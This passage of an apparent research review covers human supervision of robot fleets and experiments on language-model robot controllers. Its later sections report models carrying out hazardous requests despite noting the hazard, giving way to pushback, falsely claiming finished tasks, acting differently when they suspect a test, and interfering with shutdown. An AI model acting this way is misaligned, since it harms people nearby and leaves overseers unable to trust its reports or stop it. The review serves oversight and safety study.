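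Robots also need people when nothing has gone wrong. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that need staff to load and clean them and receive their deliveries, as well as rescue them. On the study's normalized daily scale, one robot needed about 29 minutes of staff time and four needed 96–100 minutes. When the simulation included this staff time, every robot fleet had more late deliveries than the human-only baseline.

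Another weakness of the original formula is that neglect time depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can run alone from the time its supervisor thinks it can. Supervisors who underestimate this time check on robots that don't need help, and those who overestimate it leave stuck robots waiting. In the study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. An update to the foundation model could suddenly create a gap between the two times by changing what the robots can do before their supervisors have adjusted.

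### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula on 12 people, mostly students and military personnel, who each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Participants had to send the drones to targets, reroute them around threats and answer questions from a commander. An average of 35 seconds of waiting occurred because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

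Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The drop was smallest in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even then, operators overlooked problems that the automation didn't handle.

In another version, the computer highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators fixated on its recommendations, spent their spare time trying to perfect the schedule, and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact differences between versions are unreliable, but it is plausible that advice about one problem can take attention away from others.

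The review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which supervising more robots increased workload and could reduce people's awareness of the situation, while more automation could make them complacent. According to another review, *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), people with very little to do become less alert and fall "out of the loop". The supervisor of a fleet that rarely fails may therefore be poorly prepared to handle a failure.

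A supervisor who notices a problem must still work out, before taking over, what the robot was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this reorientation from the rest of the 82 seconds, on average, between selecting a troubled drone and sending it a solution. A crew chief needs only six seconds because a single image usually shows the whole problem, but a person who takes over from a vision-language-action model halfway through packing a box also needs to know what is already inside. If reorientation added 30 seconds to each one-minute fix in the earlier example, fan-out would fall from 10 to 7, even without a queue. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* points out that Fleet-DAgger, a method that sends human help to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks, assumes that supervisors can switch between robots immediately.

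In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 university and research staff and PhD students watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. The effect was moderate (partial η² = 0.10, roughly a tenth of the variation that the other factors didn't explain), and only five participants counted as experienced. The researchers also seem to have analyzed the 108 runs as if they were independent, although each person contributed four, so the result is less certain than the published p-value of 0.006 suggests.

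### Fewer and better alerts

A robot maker could reply that nobody should have to watch a fleet continuously, because software can call a person when a robot needs help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this. Twenty people, mainly novices, each supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking photographs of objects it had detected.

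In one session, the participants received no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert if, for example, the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the remaining session, alerts came from a network that the researchers had trained on 134 simulated missions to request help when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to be useful.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
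|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, people received 37% fewer interruptions than with fixed rules, and the robot explored 14% more ground. The effect on workload was fairly strong (Kendall's W = 0.53, where 1 means all participants ranked the three conditions in the same order). Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds instead of 14, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the photographs.

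Better alerts reduce the load, at least with one robot. But 37% of the learned system's alerts led to no useful help, and that share could be much higher in a warehouse, where failures are rarer. Ten minutes is also too short to measure alarm fatigue, the gradual tendency to stop taking alerts seriously.

The learned system also measured the value of help by how much new ground the robot covered afterward. Such a system would be unlikely to call a supervisor when a robot is making rapid progress on the wrong job. Confidence thresholds have a similar gap, because they don't trigger a request for help when an arm makes a mistake with high confidence. Plus One partly covers this gap with a second camera that checks where each parcel landed.

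Making robots more capable also helps, though sometimes only a little. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. ZME Science reports that one person successfully supervised more than 100 robots in a US military research program, with brief moments of overload, and compares the job to playing a real-time strategy game.

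Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found in a series of experiments that handling robots in groups is necessary at large scale but makes it harder to observe and direct any one of them. A warehouse can similarly put thousands of robots under a few people by having those people manage aisles and totals. Nobody is then likely to notice one robot behaving oddly unless it affects the totals.

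### From the simulator to the warehouse

The queueing arithmetic applies equally well to warehouses and drones, provided the operator uses its own failure and repair times. The attention problems probably carry over too, since they come from people dividing their attention. The measured numbers transfer much less well.

Warehouses have several advantages over the experiments. An ignored drone may fly into a threat area, while a stuck transport robot usually just holds up traffic. Warehouse staff also practice the same short interventions every day, whereas most of Cummings and Mitchell's participants had only 90 to 120 minutes of training. In other ways, the experiments look too optimistic. The sessions lasted 10 to 30 minutes rather than a full shift, and participants knew that something would soon go wrong. With fixed rules, Jiang and Paris's participants received an alert about every 35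 seconds. Someone who has had four quiet hours may react more slowly, and a technician on the floor also has to walk to the robot.

A fleet operator could replace much of this guesswork with its own data. Under VDA 5050, the interface for transport robots described earlier, robots report both errors and changes to manual control. The time between the two would show how long each robot waited for a person, but only for problems the robot reported.

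### One model that summarizes the others

Project Eluna, Amazon's assistant for operations managers, starts with package sorting, and Greenawalt compares it to "an extra teammate". Automated Warehouse's *Amazon testing Blue Jay robot to simplify warehouse operations* adds that Eluna should eventually help with preventive safety, such as by planning job rotations that reduce employees' physical strain. Both accounts describe the pilot's launch, so they include no data on whether managers made better decisions with it.

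There is a good case for such an assistant. Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay in the drone experiment, and a model that reads all the data could point a manager to a blocked aisle she would otherwise miss.

But operators in the same experiment who received recommendations concentrated on them and lost track of the rest. A manager who asks Eluna where to move people may likewise get a sensible answer and never look for the map error that is sending too many robots down one aisle. A dashboard at least displays figures that the manager didn't ask about.

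A summary also repeats the errors in its data. If a robot arm has recorded failed stows as successes, the manager might see the same false result on the dashboard and in Eluna's answer, and think two independent sources had confirmed it.

Safety alarms should therefore reach a person without passing through the assistant. Amazon could test how Eluna handles other problems by adding known faults, such as a station that suddenly drops twice as many items, to a copy of a building's data and counting how many Eluna mentions without a prompt.

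## Experiments on robots controlled by language models

Some robot controllers output text as well as movement commands, so an overseer can read what the robot is supposed to do next. Researchers have tested whether this text matches the robot's movements, whether models decline dangerous jobs, and whether they report their results correctly. Nearly all of these tests used simulators or single laboratory robots, and none took place in a warehouse.

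### Plans that the robot doesn't follow

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) that writes a short plan before it moves. The plan lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done and the next step. The model then generates movements with the plan as part of its input.

A model can act against a plan it has just written because its training does not measure whether its movements achieve what the text describes. The model learns from demonstrations, and half of its training score depends on writing the right text and half on reproducing the demonstrated movement. If the camera image usually reveals which object comes next, the model can learn to rely on the image and largely ignore the text. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found signs of this in more than 420,000 runs. Four of the five VLAs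 they studied gave the instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene alone revealed the goal.

In an unfamiliar scene, a robot's movements may not match its written plan. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the gripper reached for the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

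To measure the mismatch, the researchers have the model generate ten candidate movements for each written step and simulate each movement to its end. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, then receives the written step, an image from the start of the task and an image of the predicted result. It scores the movement 1 if the step has been achieved and 0 if it hasn't, and the robot carries out the first candidate that scores 1.

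With this check, the model completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks, an improvement of up to 8 percentage points. Using ten candidates instead of one raised success on new combinations of familiar tasks by 15 points. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, success fell to 45%, still over 17 points better than the next-best method. The model's weights did not change, so it could already produce a movement that matched its plan often, but not reliably.

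These results depend on a simulator that predicts the outcome of each movement almost perfectly. A real arm would need a learned model to predict outcomes, which would be less accurate. GPT-4o also made mistakes when objects were hidden or the contact between gripper and object was hard to see, and both problems are common in a full storage compartment. The check compares the movement only with the plan, so if the plan names the wrong product, the check makes the robot more likely to pick that product.

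### How much the written reasoning matters

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted mismatches between the text and the movements produced by DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new text before every ten movement steps. Whenever the text announced a grasp or a release, they checked whether the gripper's fingers moved more than 2 mm in the right direction during those ten steps. The fingers did so in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the other 76.1%.

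The last figure may have a harmless explanation, because a robot may need several rounds of ten steps to reach a bowl before it can close its gripper. It is harder to explain why, when the text announced a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%. The robot still completed 79% of its simulated tasks, even though the text was a poor guide to what the gripper would do.

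Karnik and colleagues then used another model to correct the text as DeepThinkVLA generated it. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. These differences could be due to chance, and the test was too small to rule out a real effect of up to about 10 points.

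Correcting the text did reduce collisions with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 simulated clips that were hardest for it. The link between text and movement therefore has to be tested separately for each model.

Whether a robot's written reasoning affects its actions can also depend on the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on ten tasks set in the same scene, where the image doesn't reveal which task the operator wants. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time with correct instructions and 11.5% of the time with instructions that named the wrong object. When the researchers kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model writes for the correct one, success recovered to 59.3%. They had predicted a fuller recovery, to within 5 to 15 points of the original rate. Because the robot relies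 on its reasoning in these tasks, wrong reasoning can also mislead it.

These findings are compatible. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the robot still had the correct instruction, so the reasoning added little. In Trinh and colleagues' test, only the reasoning identified the right goal. A picking arm facing a compartment of different products is closer to the second situation, because the image can't show which product the customer ordered. The arm's reasoning text could therefore matter for choosing the product and still be a poor guide to when the gripper will open.

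Developers can train a model so that its actions match its text more closely. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), such training raised the agreement between the stated and actual gripper state from 69.8% to 91.8%. Having a model write text before it acts is less effective without this training. In *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), the VLA wrote down its answer before moving, but the robot did not reliably act on it.

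Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, checked five links between what a driving model sees, writes and does. After basic training, all five links held in 27.7% of cases. Rewarding accurate driving raised this to 43.4%. Rewarding consistency as well raised it to 61.4% but slightly reduced accuracy. In one scene with an added cyclist, the model rewarded only for accurate driving wrote that it should slow down, then sped up.

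Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency between a model's text and its action doesn't prove that the text guided the action. A model can choose its movement in some other way and write a justification that happens to fit. An overseer can treat a mismatch as a warning sign, but a match is much weaker evidence that the model works as its text describes.

### Reading the network instead of the text

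Researchers can also look for information in the network's internal numbers. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted linear probes to four VLAs. A probe takes the average internal state x at one layer of the network and estimates a quantity such as the height of the gripper:

estimate = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b come from labeled examples. If the estimate is above a chosen limit, the researchers add the smallest correction u that brings it down to the limit:

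u = (limit − estimate) × w / ‖w‖²

Suppose w is (3, 4), the estimate is 12 and the limit is 7. Since ‖w‖² = 3² + 4² = 25, the correction is −5/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). This changes the estimate by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5, which brings it down to 7.

The probes estimated the gripper's position well, with R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is not very surprising for some of the models, which also receive measurements of the robot's position as input. The probes were clearly worse at estimating the model's next action, which would be more useful for an overseer to know.

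The corrections worked fairly well on a real arm running Pi0.5, the model from the Siemens trial. The arm had to pick up a mug of coffee by the handle, because gripping the rim put one of its fingers in the coffee. It used the handle in 14% of runs without help, 46% with a better-worded instruction and 74% with the internal correction. In another task, it had to choose a banana rather than a metal fork to put in a blender. It chose the banana in 52% of runs without help, in 40% with a special instruction and in all 50 runs with the correction.

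The formula guarantees that the probe's estimate stays within the limit, but the robot's behavior may not match that estimate. In 26% of runs, the robot still had a finger in the coffee. For a simple height limit, Buurmeijer and colleagues also got good results by clipping the commanded movement, which requires no access to the network.

More abstract information, such as whether the model has detected a failed stow, is harder to find. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explains that researchers can label a language model's internal features from the words linked to them, whereas a VLA outputs movement. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) notes that information can be present in a network without affecting its decisions. A probe for false stow reports would also need labeled examples of such reports.

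### Dangerous instructions

A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven models with openly harmful instructions. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but never refused when controlling a physical robot.

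Warehouse supervisors rarely ask for harm outright, so a more realistic danger is an ordinary request that is unsafe in a particular scene. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) presents eleven such tasks in simulated laboratories and kitchens. In one, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs cooling in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for reagents. The model can always access the information that reveals the hazard. If it declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times without adding anything about the hazard.

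Across six models, the share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. The rate was higher with the arm in all eleven tasks. The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The last column of the table gives results for versions of the tasks that the robot could complete safely, for instance by putting a knife on a clear strip of worktop instead of in a toy box.

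| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe with simulated arm | Took the safe alternative when controlling a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 2% | 80% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 12% | 80% | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 42% | 90% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% across all settings | 11–31% across all settings | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 16% |

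In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model pointed out the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, noted that mixing bleach and hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured anyway, and told the operator that the instructions had called for it. The model followed the wording of a request whose author would almost certainly have wanted it to stop, and the failure did not involve clumsiness or concealment.

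When models first declined a request, they gave way to pushback in 10% of chat runs and 22% of robot-control runs. Most gave way after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original request in only 2 of 220 robot-control runs but gave way to pushback in 54 more. The GPT models never gave way, but they left 20% and 28% of harmless robot tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a liquid.

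SayDo has only eleven tasks, all the robots were simulated, and the models used little reasoning effort, so comparisons between individual models are tentative. The true rates of unsafe actions could also be higher, because the open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test.

Models also have much room for improvement on a larger benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests 1,092 decisions about single scenes and 540 about longer sequences. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a fully correct decision in 56.1% of the single scenes and 61.5% of the sequences.

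### False reports of success

Language models that plan a robot's steps sometimes report that they have finished when they haven't. One task in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) was to make a simulated figure sit on a couch. Gemini 4 and a DeepSeek model each gave the command to sit, reported that the figure was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that both had failed. In another task, DeepSeek cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub instead of the tub's basin. Gemini 3.8 made the same mistake at first, then moved the soap.

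*From Language to Action* (2026) compares models' beliefs about their success with the simulator's record and also finds models reporting success after failed attempts. Similar errors occur within VLAs. Karnik and colleagues found that, before any correction, DeepThinkVLA's text was right about what the gripper held in 69.3% of the cases they tested. The usual error rate is probably lower than this implies, because they built their data from scenes in which the model's statements conflicted.

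None of these examples shows an intent to deceive. The simplest explanation for the couch case is that the models treated issuing a command as proof that it had worked. In a warehouse, a false report would make the inventory wrong whether or not it was deliberate. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a benchmark that separates finishing a task from deciding to stop, tells models that an attempted action isn't enough evidence of success.

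A high success rate doesn't show that a model checks its work. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested six open models on household tasks in a text game. The best model still solved 75% of new games after the researchers removed every description of what it could observe, because the list of permitted actions contained the information it needed. It almost never retried an action that the game reported as failed.

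### Longer errands

Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰) and 21% of thirty-step tasks (0.95³⁰).

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first among 43 robot controllers compared in September 2026. It completed 22.5% of the simulated tasks on average but only 8.3% of the long ones. DM0.5, a policy built for robots, completed 19.3% overall and 19.5% of the long tasks. GPT-5.5, an older general model, completed less than 1% overall. Because GPT-6 Astra improved so much on that result, these scores may soon be out of date.

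*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a 26% success rate over 50 runs when GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly, and 48% in a hybrid setup. Both setups failed all five attempts at organizing a table.

### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model running a robot dog prevented its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated trials. Researchers disagree about whether such results come from ambiguous instructions, a drive to finish the task or self-preservation.

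Most of the evidence on whether language models resist shutdown comes from experiments without a robot. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models had a simple task to finish. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, and how often they did so depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions.

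Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about which instruction had priority. A one-week replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, supports this for one older model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with the original instructions, and in none of 100 runs with instructions that clearly put shutdown first. The true rate with the clearer instructions could still be as high as about 3%.

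Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the highest rates of shutdown resistance. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Some resistance also persisted in Palisade Research's robot simulations, although an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made it less common. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

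A drive to finish the task fits the evidence better than self-preservation, because the shutdowns came while work was unfinished. SayDo offers some indirect support, since the share of unsafe actions in robot control fell from 40% to 25% when a safe way to finish the task was available. This suggests that some of those actions came from the same drive. To separate the two explanations, researchers could announce a shutdown after the work is done, or promise that another system will finish it. If resistance disappeared in both cases, self-preservation would be an unlikely cause.

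### What carries over to warehouses

The shutdown experiments are least relevant to an ordinary protective stop, because a fleet's safety layer can cut the power whatever the model does. They are more relevant to commands that pass through ordinary software, such as an order to pause a delivery or return to a charger. A language model that plans errands and can also change the software that handles these commands could interfere with them. An operator can prevent this by denying the model write access to that software.

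Many of these problems also don't arise with most of today's warehouse policies, because the policies are too narrow. Robin's grasp model scores suction points, so it doesn't produce written plans that its actions could contradict or take shutdown instructions that it could misinterpret. The poor results on long errands matter less for arms, whose picks usually take seconds, than for a robot like the new Proteus, which is supposed to plan its own errands.

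Hazardous goods are a more immediate concern for robots that take plain-language orders. A model might recognize that bleach should not go next to acid and still put it there because a supervisor said it was fine. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each action against the records. Warehouses often already have the necessary data, so a written rule could block the move if the two products must be kept apart. Operators could also test models on their own goods before using them. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which presents a software kit for such tests, reports that each of its two small benchmarks took under two days to set up and run on a first model.

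DeepThinkVLA's results are a good reason to check a VLA's written plans before saving them as an explanation of what the robot did. Karnik and colleagues' comparison needs only the written text and the width of the gripper's opening, so an operator that logs both could repeat it after every model update.

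## Which unwanted behaviors the present records could miss

No published study has searched a warehouse fleet for alignment-relevant behavior, so we can only infer what the records could miss, based on what each instrument measures. For example, telemetry includes protective stops but not crushed boxes. Researchers have documented some of the six behaviors below in working warehouses, in an ordinary form, and others only in laboratories or simulators. For the rest, there is little more than an argument that they could happen.

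### Careless ways to meet a target

Suppose developers train a picking arm to maximize items per hour, and it learns to drag each item across the items next to it, which saves half a second but tears packaging. The telemetry would show a fast arm with few errors, and item tracking would show the right products leaving the shelf. The damage would appear only on video, in a human inspection or in customer returns. If the arm's pace strained the people working beside it, only injury records would show the strain.

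Simulated tests suggest that counting completed tasks misses a lot of careless work. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety limits to two existing sets of tasks for vision-language-action models (VLAs). On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. Fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of their runs. Some limits are strict. Pushing a neighboring object more than 5 mm counts as a violation, as does a contact force above 200 newtons, so many of these runs would have done no harm in a warehouse. *SafeStage* (2026), which used different tasks and rules, classed 71% of successful runs as unsafe.

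Robots that drive show a similar gap. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) found that six navigation agents touched an obstacle in 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful runs, in a simulator that let them slide along whatever they hit. In a warehouse, the laser scanner would prevent many of these contacts, and the careless driving would appear in telemetry as frequent protective stops.

These studies scored policies on whether they finished a task, not on speed. They show that counting successes misses careless work, but they do not show that a throughput target causes it. The nearest example from a working warehouse is Amazon's stowing robot, which continued after detecting an elastic band in the way because its engineers judged the attempt worth the time.

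An operator can test whether the target contributes to damage by running the robot on the same goods with a lower target. Damage from haste should fall, while damage from a worn gripper should continue. The test is easy if the target is a software setting. If training has built the target into a network's weights, developers would have to retrain a copy of the network.

### False reports of finished work

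Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, let two frontier models control simulated robot arms on 30 tasks and decide for themselves when they had finished. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%. *CodeActionBench* (2026) found much lower rates, from 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts. Its models are asked whether they succeeded when they end an attempt, which may make their answers more accurate, but its tasks also differ. In one of Bai and colleagues' trials on a real arm, a program placed three dominoes without checking their spacing and falsely declared the task complete.

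In a warehouse, telemetry and item tracking would both record such a job as finished, though joint data might contain a clue to the failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated runs that the robot had flagged as successful. Joint data revealed almost all the false successes when the task was to transfer an object, but only some when the task was to insert one, which is closer to stowing. Camera images were more reliable for insertion. The transfer result depended on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would not pick up.

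Images are more promising. Bai and colleagues gave the final camera frames to a model instance that had not taken part in the task. It identified 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra's claims, the judge was also GPT-6 Astra, but without the task history. Automatic checks on each grasp and placement helped much less, because a robot can carry out each step correctly and still fail the task. In a smaller test, these checks lowered the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim from 87.5% to 81.2%.

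A technician can tell a faulty policy from a faulty machine by moving the same policy to another arm. False reports that stay with the old arm probably come from a dirty lens or a bad sensor, while false reports on every arm with the same model version more likely come from the policy. Even a policy fault may have an ordinary explanation. *ReViP* (2026) links false completion in VLAs to an imbalance between camera input and the robot's measurements of its own position. *Done, But Not Sure* adds that a model may have misjudged the scene or may use the success report as its default way to end a task, and that its behavior alone doesn't reveal which. The inventory is wrong in both cases, so an operator can restrict the policy before anyone identifies the cause.

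### Better behavior under test than in service

Most policies that do well in tests but badly in service have probably encountered conditions that the tests left out. Bai and colleagues ran five tasks both in simulation and on a real arm. Claude's success rate fell from 80.0% in simulation to 39.4% on the real arm, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 75.4% to 56.9%. Depth errors, slightly misaligned cameras and slipping grasps all contributed. Scene changes partway through a task can also cause failures. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), they spoiled 20.8% to 56.1% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

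Rare behavior can also escape a test by chance. If each trial independently has a probability p of showing the behavior, the chance of seeing nothing in 100,000 trials is (1 − p)^100,000. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000:

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

After 100,000 trials without an event, an operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 100,000. In a fleet that performs a million actions a day, that limit equals about 30 events a day. The true number may well be zero, but lowering the limit to one a day would take about 3 million trials without an event. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every event. If they miss half, the limit rises from 30 to 60 a day.

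The version of this behavior relevant to alignment would be a controller acting differently because it recognizes a test. SayDo, the benchmark of robot tasks with hidden hazards, offers weak evidence of this. Alt found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and Alt found no systematic effect on outcomes. In the bleach-and-acid episode, the model reasoned that it might be in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but concluded that pouring was probably the expected response.

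If warehouse robots behaved differently during tests, their test results would differ from audits of their ordinary work. The gap might simply reflect differences between the test situations and that work. To check, testers can recreate situations that robots recorded in service and vary only the signs of a test. If the robots' behavior still differed, that would show that those signs affect it, though a vision-language-action (VLA) model might be reacting to something as innocent as the lighting in the test cell.

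### Slow drift after retraining

Warehouses have to retrain their models because goods and equipment change. Hudson and colleagues write that the learned planner for Amazon's stowing robot needs new training data whenever the robot's movements change. An update can make some skills worse while the average improves. In *F4R* (2026), which retrains a policy on its own failures, one update raised success at putting fruit in a basket from 65% to 100% but lowered success at putting a cup on a coaster from 60% to 50%, so the average rose from 62.5% to 75%. A second update raised success on the cup task to 90%.

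Drift can be hard to detect if each step is small. In Amazon's 100,000 stow attempts, the robot damaged items 244 times. If every update raised that number by 5%, the first would add about 12 cases, less than the variation of about 16 that chance alone produces. After twelve updates, the robot would damage about 438 items per 100,000 attempts. An operator who compared each version only with the one before it might never notice the increase, but a comparison with the original version would show a large difference.

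Changes in movement are a poor substitute for such a reference. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared several ways of updating a robot's skills. The method whose actions changed most made the most progress on its task but retained the least of what it had learned.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) mentions a study in which pretrained VLAs resisted forgetting old skills when training also included some earlier data. It also warns that robots lose accuracy through hardware wear and changes in calibration. A technician can tell whether retraining caused a decline by running the old and new versions on the same robot with the same goods. If only the new version does badly, the retraining is at fault, and if both do badly, the technician should check the robot or the goods.

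### The same wrong action across a fleet

Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 0.1% chance of making a particular error on a given day. The operator should expect an average of one error a day. If the errors are independent, five or more would occur on only about 0.4% of days.

If the robots share both the fault and its trigger, all 1,000 may make the error together. In the extreme case, this happens on one day in 1,000 and no errors happen on the other 999. The long-run average is still one error a day, but an operator who watched the fleet for 100 days would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. Those 100,000 robot-days provide only about 100 independent trials, so the upper limit on the error rate after a clean record is about 3% per day, instead of 3 in 100,000 per robot-day. Real fleets fall between this extreme and full independence, because robots that share a model still meet different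 goods and scenes.

A missing instruction is a plausible shared trigger for unwanted behavior. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six simulated policies an empty instruction. All six began to move in every run, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Telling the policies in writing to stay still unless they had a task stopped none of them. If a software fault sent empty instructions to every arm in a fleet, many arms might start the same unrequested job. This is an inference, since the study tested single simulated robots.

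Telemetry would show a cluster of matching errors if the robots' own software detected the problem. If it didn't, the first trace might be a series of wrong items at the next barcode reader. Most such failures would be ordinary bugs, like the map change behind the AGV accident in 2019. Returning some of the robots to the previous version helps distinguish a bad model from a bad map or a network fault, since either of those would affect both groups, but it doesn't explain why the new model behaves as it does.

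### Delayed or ignored corrections

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained not to perform a certain task. Some of these policies never turned on a simulated stove when they controlled the robot from the start. But whenever the original policy began the task and one of these policies took over halfway, it turned on the stove. Apparently, the training had taught them not to start the task but hadn't taught them to abandon it once it was under way.

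A policy that leaves the prohibited task unfinished can also be dangerous, since some dropped the bottle they were holding. Liu and colleagues then trained a policy to hold still at every stage of the task. It completed the task after 1.3% of takeovers, with no recorded drops, and mostly kept its other skills. An operator who corrects a policy should therefore test the correction on jobs in progress as well as on new ones.

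These policies did not deliberately resist correction. Language models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory experiments, including Palisade Research's experiment with a robot dog, but nobody has reported this from a warehouse. Warehouse telemetry would show an ignored pause command only if someone stored the time of the command alongside the robot's later movements. Delays also have ordinary causes, such as a lost network connection.

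To find the cause, an investigator needs to know whether the command arrived, whether the policy's output changed, and whether the motors responded. If the command never arrived, the network is at fault. If the policy's output changed but the robot kept moving, the problem is mechanical or in the motor control. The policy is the most likely cause only when the command reached it and its output stayed the same.

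### Behaviors and instruments compared

In the table, "laboratory" includes simulations, and the entries for each instrument are inferences from what it measures.

| Behavior | Telemetry | Item tracking | Video and human review | Injury reports | Evidence so far | How to tell it from an ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work to meet a target | Fast work, few errors, perhaps more protective stops | Right item in the right place | Damage, displaced items | Strains or impacts, often later | Hand-written form observed in a warehouse; careless success by learned policies only in the laboratory | Lower the target and keep the goods the same |
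| False report of finished work | Job marked as finished | Success until a later scan or count | Missing or misplaced item, if the view is clear | Usually none | Laboratory | Move the policy to another machine |
| Better behavior under test | Normal during the test | Normal during the test | Worse results in audits of ordinary work | Only if someone is hurt in service | Mostly inferred; weak laboratory evidence | Recreate real situations and vary only the signs of a test |
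| Slow drift after retraining | Small changes in timing or retries | Gradual rise in drops or missing items | Gradual rise in damage | Too few cases to show a trend | Laboratory | Run old and new versions on the same robot and goods |
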